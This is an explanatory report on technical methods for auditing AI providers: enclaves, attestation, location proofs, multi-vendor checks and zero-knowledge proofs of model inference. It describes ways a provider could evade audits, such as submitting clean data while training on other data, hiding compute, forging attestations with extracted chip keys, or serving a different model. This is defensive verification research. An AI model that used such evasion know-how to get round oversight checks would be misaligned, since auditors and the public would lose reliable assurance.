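A provider doesn't need to mislead the model if it can choose what the model reads. It could submit a clean set of files every week and train on a different set. NO would be the correct answer for the submitted files. The *deployed model* assumption has the same weakness.

The commenter disliked letting the parties submit their own data for this reason, and wanted the enclave to connect to the provider's data centre and make many queries itself. A false account would then be harder to keep consistent, although the provider would still operate the machines that replied. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* would add evidence from taps on the data centre's network and cross-check it with repeated computation and physical monitoring. The training could also run in an enclave that hashes the data it reads, so that the auditor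 could compare those hashes with the ones from the weekly check.

Even this would cover only the participating machines. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) separates three questions: whether a provider's declarations are accurate, whether the declared work follows the rules, and whether the declarations are complete. Enclaves can help with accuracy and rule-following. They are much weaker on completeness, because the operator can start a second enclave on the same machine and neither enclave can detect the other.

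Hiding a small share of a data centre's computing capacity can be enough to reach a proposed treaty limit. In Gloria Z's example, a data centre has 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and its owner conceals 1 per cent of this capacity. The hidden part performs 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. In under four months it would reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the strict threshold in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed treaty to limit AI development internationally.

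Rinberg proposes bringing back a human auditor periodically. The auditor would first work inside the provider, as METR's staff do at Anthropic, and decide which questions were worth asking. Each question would become a plan that ran every week. On later visits, the auditor would confirm that the checks were still connected to the real production systems and look for new questions. Some of this work requires knowledge that even a very capable model in an enclave would lack, such as how the provider's scheduling software assigns jobs to machines.

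According to Rinberg, the auditor's access to the whole system provides assurance that nothing else is going on. At best, this is true during the visit, and only if the auditor finds everything. A provider could pause hidden training before an announced inspection. The provider must also let someone in and trust them with its secrets. In return, nobody has to read the training data in the weeks between visits.

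### What the prototypes can do

Rinberg's team has released its code and a public demonstration, which runs on Tinfoil's protected machines. The demonstration runs example plans from start to finish in a real enclave, and anyone can check whether the running software matches the published version.

The worked example concerns a similar conflict, over a provider's monitoring of its customers. The provider wants to search for misuse visible only across many conversations, while customers want it to retain nothing. Rinberg proposes that the provider keep encrypted logs that only the enclave can read, and query the enclave within limits the customer has signed. In the demonstration, a user submits chat messages, and a fictional provider may ask only how many concern work and how many are personal. The enclave releases the totals under a privacy rule with a minimum group size of three. This arrangement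 is weaker than zero data retention, because the logs still exist and a security failure could expose them.

The prototype is not ready for real secrets. Any visitor can sign in as both parties and read both sets of data, and a restart may erase the plans. Nobody with a motive to break the protocol has tried to, and Rinberg reports no trial of the weekly check at an AI company.

The two related experiments have other gaps. Duddu and He used a real enclave and hostile questions, but only public datasets and models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Rowstron used a far more capable closed model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, but only simulated the enclave. Gemini ran on Google's servers, so in a real audit Google would have received the private files the auditor was not allowed to see.

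## What enclaves require of the chip maker and the machine's host

An attestation is convincing only if nothing but a genuine chip can sign it. In autumn 2025, researchers with physical access to servers obtained signing keys that let them forge attestations. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the method in a real attack.

A forged attestation defeats the check that each side makes before uploading its secrets. In the Gemini pilot, AVERI could have guarded against a false certificate from Google's service by checking the chip's own signature, but a signature forged with a stolen key would look genuine too. A provider could then read the auditor's questions and sign any score, and relying parties would find an attestation that appeared valid in the transparency log.

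The stolen key could come from a machine other than the one the provider claims to be using. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attestation certifies which code is running but not where, and puts the cost of the physical attacks at under $1,000. A dishonest provider could therefore buy a server, extract its key in private and present the server as one in a guarded data centre.

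The other parties have to trust whoever holds the machine not to tamper with it. In an audit, the holder may be the provider, as when Google hosted the test of its own model. The provider also has the clearest motive to read the test questions or improve the score. If the auditor holds the machine instead, the provider has to worry that its weights could leak.

### What the chip makers promise

The chip makers reply that they never claimed their products could resist such attacks. Intel (2025) said the first attack fell outside the protection its memory encryption offers, and cited a 2021 publication in which its engineers had explained the limits. It did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. When researchers extended their work to newer processors, Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) stated that the company's position had not changed.

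A technical paper from Intel (2026) lists the protection that its enclaves give to data in memory.

| Protection | Against software attacks | Against physical attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy: nobody else can read the data | Yes | Partial |
| Integrity: nobody can alter the data unnoticed | Yes | None in the basic mode, partial in a stronger mode |
| Anti-replay: nobody can put back an old copy of the data | Yes | None |

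AMD took the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), which ruled out any mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope for its enclaves, and in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, which responded to a separate report. In practice, AMD has begun to narrow this exclusion. According to Asad and colleagues, its current firmware checks for one kind of memory tampering at startup, and the attestation records that the check took place.

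NVIDIA stated the limits of its GPU's protection two years before the disclosures. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, said the GPU should resist "basic" physical attacks but treated "sophisticated" ones as out of scope. The GPU encrypts what it sends and receives, but the CPU maker's technology protects the data in main memory, so adding a GPU doesn't strengthen that data's protection.

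These exclusions are defensible for ordinary cloud customers, whose host has little reason to attack its own hardware. Asad and colleagues explain that AMD's design trusts whoever has physical custody of the machine but distrusts whoever operates the software, although both are usually the same cloud company. That division is hard to justify when the host is also the provider under audit.

A thorough fix would need new hardware. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) traces the main attacks to a design choice that current server enclaves share. Intel's older enclaves for consumer processors resisted attacks of this kind, but Intel discontinued them, partly because of their performance. Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust replacement. The researchers behind the newest attack recommended software changes in the meantime, though these are likely to be expensive.

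Intel advises relying parties to understand how well the machines they trust are physically protected. A customer who sees only a score and a valid signature cannot follow this advice unless someone also provides evidence about the machine's location or owner.

### Whom an enclave audit relies on

The host is one of several parties whose conduct matters.

| Party | What it has to do | What can happen if it fails |
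|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Build chips without back doors, guard its signing keys and certify only genuine chips | Someone could obtain a valid certificate for a fake enclave |
| Firmware author, usually the chip maker | Write the chip's internal software without serious flaws and repair any that appear | The host could get into the enclave through software |
| Cloud operator or other host | Leave the hardware alone and keep the machine running | The host could read secrets, forge a result or prevent one |
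| Attestation service, if the parties use one | Check signatures honestly against correct, current reference values | It could approve an ordinary machine as an enclave |
| Whoever rebuilds the enclave's software | Compile the published source and report any mismatch | An altered program could pass as the published one |

The chip maker often fills more than one of these roles. According to Nertney, for example, NVIDIA burns a private key into each H100 and destroys its own copies during manufacture. Customers cannot confirm that the copies were destroyed. NVIDIA also writes the GPU's firmware, supplies the reference values for it and runs a service that checks attestations. Customers can check attestations locally instead, but may then be using an out-of-date list of revoked chips.

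Firmware can fail even if nobody touches the hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes a software-only flaw, disclosed in April 2026, that let a malicious host forge AMD attestations. A chip maker can usually repair such flaws with an update, although an update cannot remove the host's physical access. Trask and colleagues note that the signing key depends on the firmware version, so a machine cannot claim to run a newer version than it does, and a careful auditor can refuse old versions.

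One honest person can expose a software substitution by rebuilding the software. The machine's host must itself be honest, however, because a dishonest host can compromise the audit and there may be nobody else present to notice.

### Showing where a machine is

Several remedies accept the hardware as it is and try to show that the machine is in safe hands. Rezabek and colleagues propose a proof that an enclave is running in a particular company's data centre. It relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip in the server that records which software the server started with. In its stronger form, the proof works as follows:

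1. The cloud company certifies that the TPM belongs to a server in its data centre.
2. The server creates a signing key that works only while the server is running the recorded software, and the TPM vouches for this key.
3. The enclave puts a hash of the matching public key into its own attestation.
4. The auditor sends a nonce, checks the chip maker's and the cloud company's signatures, and confirms that the hash and the software records match.

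Without the link in step 3, an attacker could combine a genuine attestation from a machine at home with a genuine TPM record from a rented cloud server. Comparing the software records would not expose this, because two servers with the same software produce the same records. Rezabek and colleagues proved that their protocol prevents this attack even if the attacker controls all the software on the host, and they built a version on Google Cloud with Intel processors.

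This form of the proof requires renting a whole physical server. A customer who rents an ordinary virtual machine gets a TPM simulated in software and must trust the cloud company to run it properly. Both forms of the proof assume that the cloud company does not tamper with its own hardware. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party" because it would lose more in reputation and future business from an attack than it could gain. This assumption is reasonable only when the cloud company has no stake in the audit. In the Gemini pilot, a location proof would have shown that the machine was in Google's data centre, which AVERI already knew.

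A simpler remedy is for the owner to endorse the machine by signing a statement that it owns the processor with a given identifier. Each processor's identifier is unique and appears in its attestation or the accompanying certificate, so the auditor can check that the two match. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) sets out a draft format for such statements on Intel machines. Owners, cloud companies or firms acting for them sign the statements. Intel does not, so the auditor has to trust the signer.

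The draft provides no way to withdraw a single endorsement before it expires, and Intel's software sets a lifetime of five years unless the signer chooses another. A server sold after two years could therefore carry its former owner's endorsement for three more. To prevent this, the draft recommends resetting the machine when it changes hands, which gives it a new identifier.

Sakurai's design covers Intel, AMD and Arm processors and lets the owner revoke an endorsement at any time. On Intel machines it added about five milliseconds to each check. It also makes stolen signing keys less useful. The chip maker's certificate ties each key to its processor, so a key stolen from an unlisted server would fail the owner's check, and an attacker would need one from an approved machine. The auditor has to trust the owner's guards, technicians and purchasing department, since someone could have tampered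 with the server before delivery.

AMD has a narrower scheme, which is meant for cloud companies and works only on AMD's chips. AMD certifies special signing keys for registered companies, and an attestation signed with one shows which company it came from.

Organisations other than the owner can also help decide which machines to approve. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a public list that matches processors to physical locations. Several independent organisations run the list and add a machine by majority vote, on evidence that can include a visit by members or tamper-evident radio tags. An auditor who relies on the list has to trust most of the members and assume that nobody has interfered with the machine since they examined it.

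Sakurai considers this procedure more costly than a certificate from the owner. The cost would be a serious obstacle for a cloud company with a million servers, but an audit facility might need only a few. A list seems better than an owner's word for such a facility, particularly if auditors and a regulator are among the voters.

### Neutral hosts and revoked chips

All these methods identify the host or the machine's location, but they don't make the host neutral. The parties still have to find a company with no stake in the result, as OpenMined did in 2024 when it ran its trial on Microsoft's computers.

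The argument from reputation is weaker for a leading model's weights than for most customers' data, because a host that also sells AI might gain a great deal from a rival's model. Reputation also restrains a company's managers more than it restrains a bribed technician, and it may not matter at all if a government orders the company to cooperate. Rezabek and colleagues suggest that a certifying authority could vouch for machines outside the cloud, using tamper-evident enclosures and records of any intrusion. The provider and the auditor could then put a machine in a room that neither could enter alone, but they would depend on whoever fitted the seals and kept the records.

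Chip makers can *revoke* a compromised chip by adding its certificate to a public list. Verifiers that check the list then reject the chip's attestations. NVIDIA's checking service, for example, rejects a GPU's evidence if any certificate behind it has been revoked. If the machine's owner has also endorsed it, the owner can withdraw that endorsement without waiting for the chip maker. Sakurai expects this to be faster.

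Revocation works only after someone discovers the compromise. A provider that had secretly taken a key from its own server would not report it, and the attestations it forged with that key would carry valid signatures. Revocation also cannot recover leaked weights or questions. If the transparency log kept each attestation with its certificates, auditors could find and repeat the tests that relied on the revoked chip, but a replacement chip of the same model would have the same physical weakness.

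The parties therefore rely on the chip maker to learn of compromised chips and revoke them promptly. They also rely on it not to revoke sound chips, which it could do to stop an audit.

### Chips from three vendors

Instead of relying on one chip maker, the parties could run the same audit on chips from three and accept the score only if all three attestations agree. To see the effect, suppose that each vendor's protection has a 5 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others. This figure is only an illustration. With p = 0.05:

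- all three fail with probability p³ = 0.000125, or 0.0125 per cent
- at least one fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.1426, or about 14.3 per cent

Forging the result requires all three vendors' machines to fail, which lowers the chance from one in 20 with a single vendor to one in 8,000. But each machine needs a copy of the weights and the questions, so the chance that at least one failure exposes them rises to about one in seven. The table adds two intermediate arrangements.

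| Arrangement | Chance that a result can be forged | Chance that secrets can leak |
|---|---|---|
| One vendor | 5% | 5% |
| Two vendors, both must agree | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Three vendors, two must agree | 0.725% | 14.3% |
| Three vendors, all must agree | 0.0125% | 14.3% |

Requiring all three to agree also lets an attacker who controls one machine block a true result by making that machine report a different score. If two matching scores are enough, the attacker needs two machines to do this, but forging a result also becomes easier.

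The best number of vendors depends on what is secret. If the model is open and the questions are published, using more vendors makes the result harder to forge and adds no risk of a leak. A provider with a valuable closed model would probably prefer one machine, because the parties can repeat a doubtful test but cannot take back leaked weights.

The auditor can limit its exposure by running all 500 questions on one machine and only 50 of them on the other two. A failure on either of those two would reveal at most a tenth of the benchmark, though agreement on 50 questions is weaker evidence about the full score. The provider can't do the same, because each machine needs the whole model.

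### When the vendors fail together

The calculation assumes that vendors' failures are independent, but the 2025 disclosures are evidence against this. The newest attack affected both Intel and AMD because, according to Sakurai, their enclaves encrypt memory in a similar way.

Even a modest shared weakness removes most of the benefit of using three vendors. Suppose one flaw has a 2 per cent chance of breaking all three vendors' chips at once, and separate flaws bring each vendor's total risk back to 5 per cent. The chance that all three fail is then about 2 per cent, or one in 50 instead of one in 8,000. The chance that at least one fails drops only from 14.3 to about 10.7 per cent. The parties would still face more than twice the risk of a leak as with one vendor, and would have much less protection against forgery than if the vendors' flaws were independent.

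NVIDIA is also a poor choice for the third vendor. Its protected GPUs work only alongside a CPU that has an enclave from Intel, AMD or Arm, so an NVIDIA attestation cannot replace one from a CPU. SecurityWeek reported that the keys obtained in 2025 could help compromise NVIDIA's GPU protection as well. An audit on an Intel processor with an NVIDIA GPU therefore needs both vendors' protection to hold, so NVIDIA adds another company to trust rather than an independent check. Arm's design would be more independent, but Sakurai had to test it on an emulator because no production hardware was available. Large models might also need the same make of GPU in all three machines.

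The host can cause a shared failure too. If all three machines are in the provider's building, the same people have physical access to each of them, and 5 per cent may be far too low an estimate for any of the chips. Using three separate hosts would reduce this dependence, but each additional host would hold another copy of the secrets.

### Company audits and audits between rival states

In an audit of a company, both sides usually answer to courts, and the chip maker is an outsider with many other customers. For most such audits, it is probably enough to use a machine hosted by a neutral cloud company, with a recent endorsement and up-to-date firmware. If the provider insists on using its own data centre, as in the Gemini pilot, anyone relying on the result should treat it as depending partly on the provider's word.

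Rival states have no common court, and each may assume that the other will cheat if it can. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a mechanism to AI chips that would act as a trusted third party between states. The devices would need enclosures able to resist "even highly-motivated nation states". Today's enclaves fall far short of this standard, since a state could spend years studying a machine on its own territory in specialised laboratories.

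The chip maker's nationality also matters. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, so a rival of the United States might fear that one secret government order could compromise all three. That state would treat them as a single vendor, however much their chips differ. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses transferring the power to approve a chip's software from the vendor to a chosen verifier. The two states would then have to agree on a verifier, and would still depend on the chip maker.

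Each state could instead insist on a chip from its own manufacturer and trust only that chip's attestation. This would work well for confirming a result, but both chips would have to process the model and the tests, so each side's secrets would pass through hardware made by the other. The conflict in the three-vendor example is at its worst here, because each side may think the other's chip is likely to contain a back door.

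Even developing the tools together carries risks. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that inspectors in a data centre might learn about its security systems while checking something else, and that a participant might try to hide a back door in the verification technology. How hard a back door would be to hide depends on the design.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says enclaves could be used to prove that a particular safety evaluation ran and gave a particular result, but concludes that AI chips need further research and development before governments could rely on them for this. States that could not agree on a chip maker or a host would have to inspect each other's sites in person or use mathematical proofs, which need no enclave.

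## Audits by mathematical proof, without trusted hardware

A cryptographic proof can show that a computer ran a particular program correctly, no matter who owned the computer or what chip it used. The provider publishes a fingerprint of its model, then proves, without revealing the weights, that the model with this fingerprint gave certain results.

### A proof for a model with two weights

A *commitment* is a fingerprint with two properties: the provider cannot later find a different model that matches it, and nobody can work out the model from it. A plain hash may lack the second property. If a model had only two small whole numbers as weights, anyone could hash every possible pair until one matched. The provider therefore appends a long random number to the weights before hashing them.

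A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a reader that a statement about the committed model is true, and reveals nothing else about the model. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with two secret weights, w = (4, −3), for income and debt. An applicant with income 5 and debt 2, or x = (5, 2), gets a score of

w·x = 4 × 5 − 3 × 2 = 14

and the bank approves any score above zero. To prove the score without showing w, the bank works with remainders after division by a prime number, here 101:

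1. The bank has already committed to w. It now picks two random numbers as a mask, r = (60, 17), commits to them as well, and announces the remainder of r·x, which is 31.
2. The auditor picks a random challenge, c = 10.
3. The bank replies with z = r + cw, which is (100, 88) in remainders.
4. The auditor checks that z fits the two commitments and that z·x has the same remainder as 31 + 10 × 14. Both give 70.

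Step 4 needs a kind of commitment that, unlike an ordinary hash, lets anyone combine the commitments to r and w into a commitment to r + cw.

If the bank had claimed a score of 15, it could have passed only by guessing the challenge before step 1, a chance of one in 101. Real systems use far larger numbers, which make the chance negligible. The auditor learns nothing more about the weights from z, because every pair of weights that gives this applicant 14 could have produced it. The bank can also calculate the challenge by hashing its commitments and claims, because it cannot control the result. The bank and auditor then don't need to exchange messages during the proof, and anyone can check it later.

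The score still reveals information about the weights. Scores for two different applicants would give the auditor two equations in two unknowns, which is enough to calculate both weights. The bank would reveal less by proving only that the score is above zero. These audits therefore need limits on their output, as enclaves do.

Real models also include steps such as rounding, which the prover must express as equations. To round a ÷ c to the nearest whole number b, the prover supplies b and a leftover s that satisfy 2a + c = 2cb + s, with s at least 0 and less than 2c. For 17 ÷ 5, this becomes 39 = 10b + s, and only b = 3 and s = 9 fit. A *zkSNARK* is a compact zero-knowledge proof that a huge number of such equations hold. Making one takes much longer than running the model, but checking it is quick.

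### ZkAudit

The rounding equation comes from *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024). The paper's system, ZkAudit, covers a model's training as well as its answers.

The provider commits to every item of training data before training starts. It then trains the model on one batch of examples at a time, adjusting the weights slightly after each batch. The provider proves that it calculated each adjustment correctly, starting from random weights or a public model, and commits to the final weights. Public random numbers set the order of the examples, because a dishonest provider could otherwise choose an order that plants hidden behaviour in the model.

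An auditor can then ask the provider to compute any function F of the data and the weights. The provider computes F privately and publishes the result, with a proof that it used the committed data and weights. The provider can decline a request that would reveal too much, such as one to print the training data.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tried four kinds of audit on two small systems, a film recommender and a classifier of flower photographs. They rented machines at $1.286 an hour, so dividing an audit's cost by that rate gives its approximate machine time.

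| Audit | Question | Cost | Machine time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censorship, to within 5 percentage points | Does the recommender rank a film lower than its own model implies? | $0.42 | 20 minutes |
| Censorship, to within 1 point | The same | $10.59 | 8 hours |
| Copyright | Does any training image resemble a rights holder's image? | $108 | 3.5 days |
| Demographic disparity | How do summary figures differ between groups? | $108 | 3.5 days |
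| Counterfactual | How do the recommendations change if the inputs or training settings change? | $8,456 | 9 months |

The censorship audit estimates a film's rank from random samples. For 90 per cent confidence, a standard formula gives the required number of samples as n = ln(20) ÷ (2ε²), where ε is the margin of error. The audit therefore needed 600 samples for a margin of 0.05 and 14,979 for a margin of 0.01.

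The counterfactual audit is the most expensive because the provider has to train the model twice and prove both runs. The paper compares its cost with the $13 million that a large American company pays on average for a financial audit, which covers a whole company rather than one small film recommender. The training costs are estimates, since the researchers trained the models in full without producing a proof for every step.

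Using arithmetic suited to proofs lowered the accuracy of three image classifiers by only 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. However, ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture, and it cannot detect whether someone tampered with the data before the provider committed to it.

The copyright audit could in principle settle disputes like the one over FrontierMath if it checked for test questions instead of the rights holder's images. OpenAI could have used it to prove that o3's training data contained nothing resembling the problems. Such a proof would miss reworded questions and any use of the problems to choose between designs. No one has come close to producing one for a large language model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports how long it would take to prove the training of models with up to 13 billion weights, but it gets these times by adding up measurements of separate operations.

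### Proving a benchmark score

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies proofs to test scores. For each question, the provider publishes the model's answer, a proof, and the hash of the weights. Anyone can check the proofs, confirm that the hash is the same for every question, and add up the score. A provider that wants to hide the individual answers can publish one further proof that covers only the total.

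This largely removes the *faithful testing* assumption for a fixed, public test, because nobody can skip a question or change a mark. It does not address *sound judgement*, and the paper acknowledges that such a result is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". It also does not prevent a provider from testing twenty models and publishing only the proof for the best one.

The proofs were also slow. Proving a single token from a toy language model with 250,000 weights took 46 minutes and required a 219-gigabyte key file. Proving 500 one-token answers in a row would have taken 16 days.

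A proven score shows that a model with a certain fingerprint earned that score, but the provider might still give customers a different model. South and colleagues suggest that the provider answer customers immediately and prove an answer only when someone challenges it. If a provider sent a tenth of its requests to a cheaper model, 44 random challenges would have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of that model's answers, since 0.9<sup>44</sup> is about 0.01. The provider would then have to prove that the audited model wrote an answer that came from the cheaper one. This works only if the provider can't predict the challenges and has to respond to them. The proof must also account for the randomness in how a language model picks words.

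### From 250,000 weights to 400 billion

Proving has become much faster since 2024. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) proved a toy model of the same size on a laptop. *ZKTorch* (2025) proved GPT-2 six times faster than an earlier system on the same hardware, and *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) reduced the time further. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed the 2024 system zkLLM on a model with 7 billion weights.

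In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) still described proofs as "computationally prohibitive" for models with tens of billions of weights. Two systems published in November have made that judgement out of date. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Solberg (2026) described the other system in *Sable*.

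| System | Model | Proving time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| ezkl, as tested by South and colleagues | nanoGPT, 250,000 weights | 2,781 s for one token | – |
| *Jolt Atlas* | nanoGPT, about 250,000 | 14 s | Apple M3 laptop |
| *ZKTorch* | GPT-2, 117 million | 599 s | CPUs |
| zkGPT, by Qu and colleagues | GPT-2 | About 22 s | CPU |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion | 388 s | GPU |
| Sable, by Solberg | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | One NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 |
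| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 58.8 s for one token after a 1,024-token prompt | One NVIDIA H100 |

The times are only roughly comparable, because the proofs cover different amounts of work. The FlashProve time is for a single request and comes from *Maverick* (2026), a paper on another checking method. In batches of 24, FlashProve processes about 110 tokens a second. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only earlier proof of the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve benefits from the model's design, which uses only about 17 billion of its weights for each token.

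FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof covers only one token, the model's most likely next one. FlashProve can also check every token of a longer reply, though by a looser standard. It does not check random choices between words or detect whether the provider cut a reply short.

Sable covers the whole reply, including where it stops and any random choices, which depend on a number the provider doesn't control. But its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. Solberg therefore recommends Sable for open models.

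Both systems prove the calculations of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary decimal calculations can give slightly different results on different machines. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 chose the same most likely token as the original in 86.3 per cent of positions. FlashProve's version of Llama 4 differed from the original in 6.8 and 9.4 per cent of positions on two sets of text. Auditing a whole-number version therefore has the same weakness as auditing a compressed copy, unless the provider also serves that version.

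In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid this problem by proving answers from ordinary commercial software without changing how it runs. So far, a proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights takes 450 seconds of GPU time, and Song has not finished part of the argument that this version reveals nothing.

### What replaces the chip maker

With a proof, neither the chip maker nor the machine's host can make a false result look true. The provider can produce the proof on its own computers, so the weights never have to leave its building. If someone tampers with those computers, the proof will fail. Anyone relying on the proof still depends on three other things.

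The proofs assume that certain problems are too hard for anyone to solve, such as finding two files with the same hash. Nobody has proved that they are, but cryptographers have tested such assumptions for decades. For Sable, Solberg calculates the chance of a false proof passing as 2<sup>−103</sup>, or about one in 10<sup>31</sup>, if the hash function behaves ideally.

Some systems, including the main version of ZkAudit, need a public file made from a secret random number. Anyone who knew the number could forge proofs. More than 75 participants helped make the file that ZkAudit uses, and the secret is safe if even one of them was honest. FlashProve and Sable build their commitments from hashes and need no such secret.

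A software bug can let a prover convince others of something false, according to *ArkLib*, a project to verify proof systems in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. FlashProve has two checking programs, a fast one and a slow reference version written in Lean, and they agreed on every test proof. But Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the protocol verified in Lean and the running code all match, as Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

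A fault in the checking program could deceive the relying party, while a fault in the proving program could leak the provider's weights. Anyone can read, run or rewrite a checking program, unlike a chip's closed firmware. If the checking program had a bug, people who had kept the old proofs could check them again with a corrected version and find any forgeries. Rechecking would not expose a forged attestation signed with a stolen key.

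### The provider still reads the questions

In an audit, the provider is the prover, so a zero-knowledge proof protects the provider's secrets. *zkComposer* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the server receives a query, runs the model and returns the answer with a proof. South and colleagues assume a public test. They also discuss private benchmarks, but their method would hide the questions only from the public, and the provider would still see them. The auditor therefore relies on the *no retention* assumption, that the provider does not keep the questions, as much as with an ordinary API.

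If the provider commits to its model before it sees the questions, it can't adjust the model to suit them. This gives the auditor one fair test. After that, the auditor must assume that the provider knows the questions and write new ones for the next model, which is tolerable when questions are cheap to write but would have been expensive for FrontierMath.

Secure multi-party computation can hide both sides' secrets. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) uses it to build an audit system called Arc. In one example, several banks train a credit model together without showing each other their customers' records. A customer might later want to know why a decision was made or whether it was fair. Even an honest auditor could reach the wrong conclusion, because a bank might supply data other than what it trained on.

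Arc prevents this with cryptographic receipts. Training produces a short receipt that ties the model to the data, and each prediction extends it to cover the customer's details and the result. The customer keeps the receipt and can later request an audit, in which the parties must show that their inputs match the receipt before they jointly calculate the answer.

The calculation requires at least one honest party, and some faster versions require an honest majority. The first requirement would be easy to accept if the provider and the auditor were the only parties, because each would need to trust only itself. Arc also lets the other parties identify anyone who breaks off an audit, whereas an enclave's host can pass off a deliberate shutdown as a crash.

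Computing time is the obstacle for language models. The cryptographic system mentioned earlier takes five minutes per token for a model with 7 billion weights. At that speed, 500 one-token answers would take about 42 hours, and 500 answers of 200 tokens would take almost a year.

*Beyond Training* cites research that combines enclaves with proofs to make checking more efficient. If an enclave held the questions and produced the proof, a compromised chip could still leak the questions but could not forge the score.

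### Audits that can afford a proof

Proving a model's answers on a fixed test is now practical if the answers are short. At FlashProve's batch speed, proving the answers to 500 multiple-choice questions with prompts of 1,024 tokens would take about 80 minutes on one H100. The proofs would fill about 9 gigabytes, and an ordinary processor could check them in under three hours. For an open model, Sable costs 6.4 cents per request of 4,096 tokens, so 500 requests would cost $32 and take about 13 hours on one GPU.

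Proving every answer still takes too much computation to be practical. Pogorelec puts FlashProve's overhead at about 72 times the GPU time of normal use, and 94 times at the heaviest load. A provider that proved only one answer in a thousand, chosen at random, would need about 7 to 9 per cent more GPU time. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full proofs for audits on demand, and enclaves or sampling for continuous, high-volume checks.

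Methods that need less computation give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that commits to the model's whole calculation in about 6 milliseconds and reveals only small parts of it for inspection, including some of the weights.

These proof systems cannot yet handle long tasks. Sable's longest test covered 16,384 tokens and FlashProve's covered 1,024, while an AI agent that works for hours may produce far more text and use outside tools, whose behaviour the proofs do not cover. The published FlashProve tests used Meta's open model, and Anthropic describes the work as "intermediate progress". A provider of a closed model could already use such a system to prove its score on a short public test, as long as it served customers the same whole-number version of the model.
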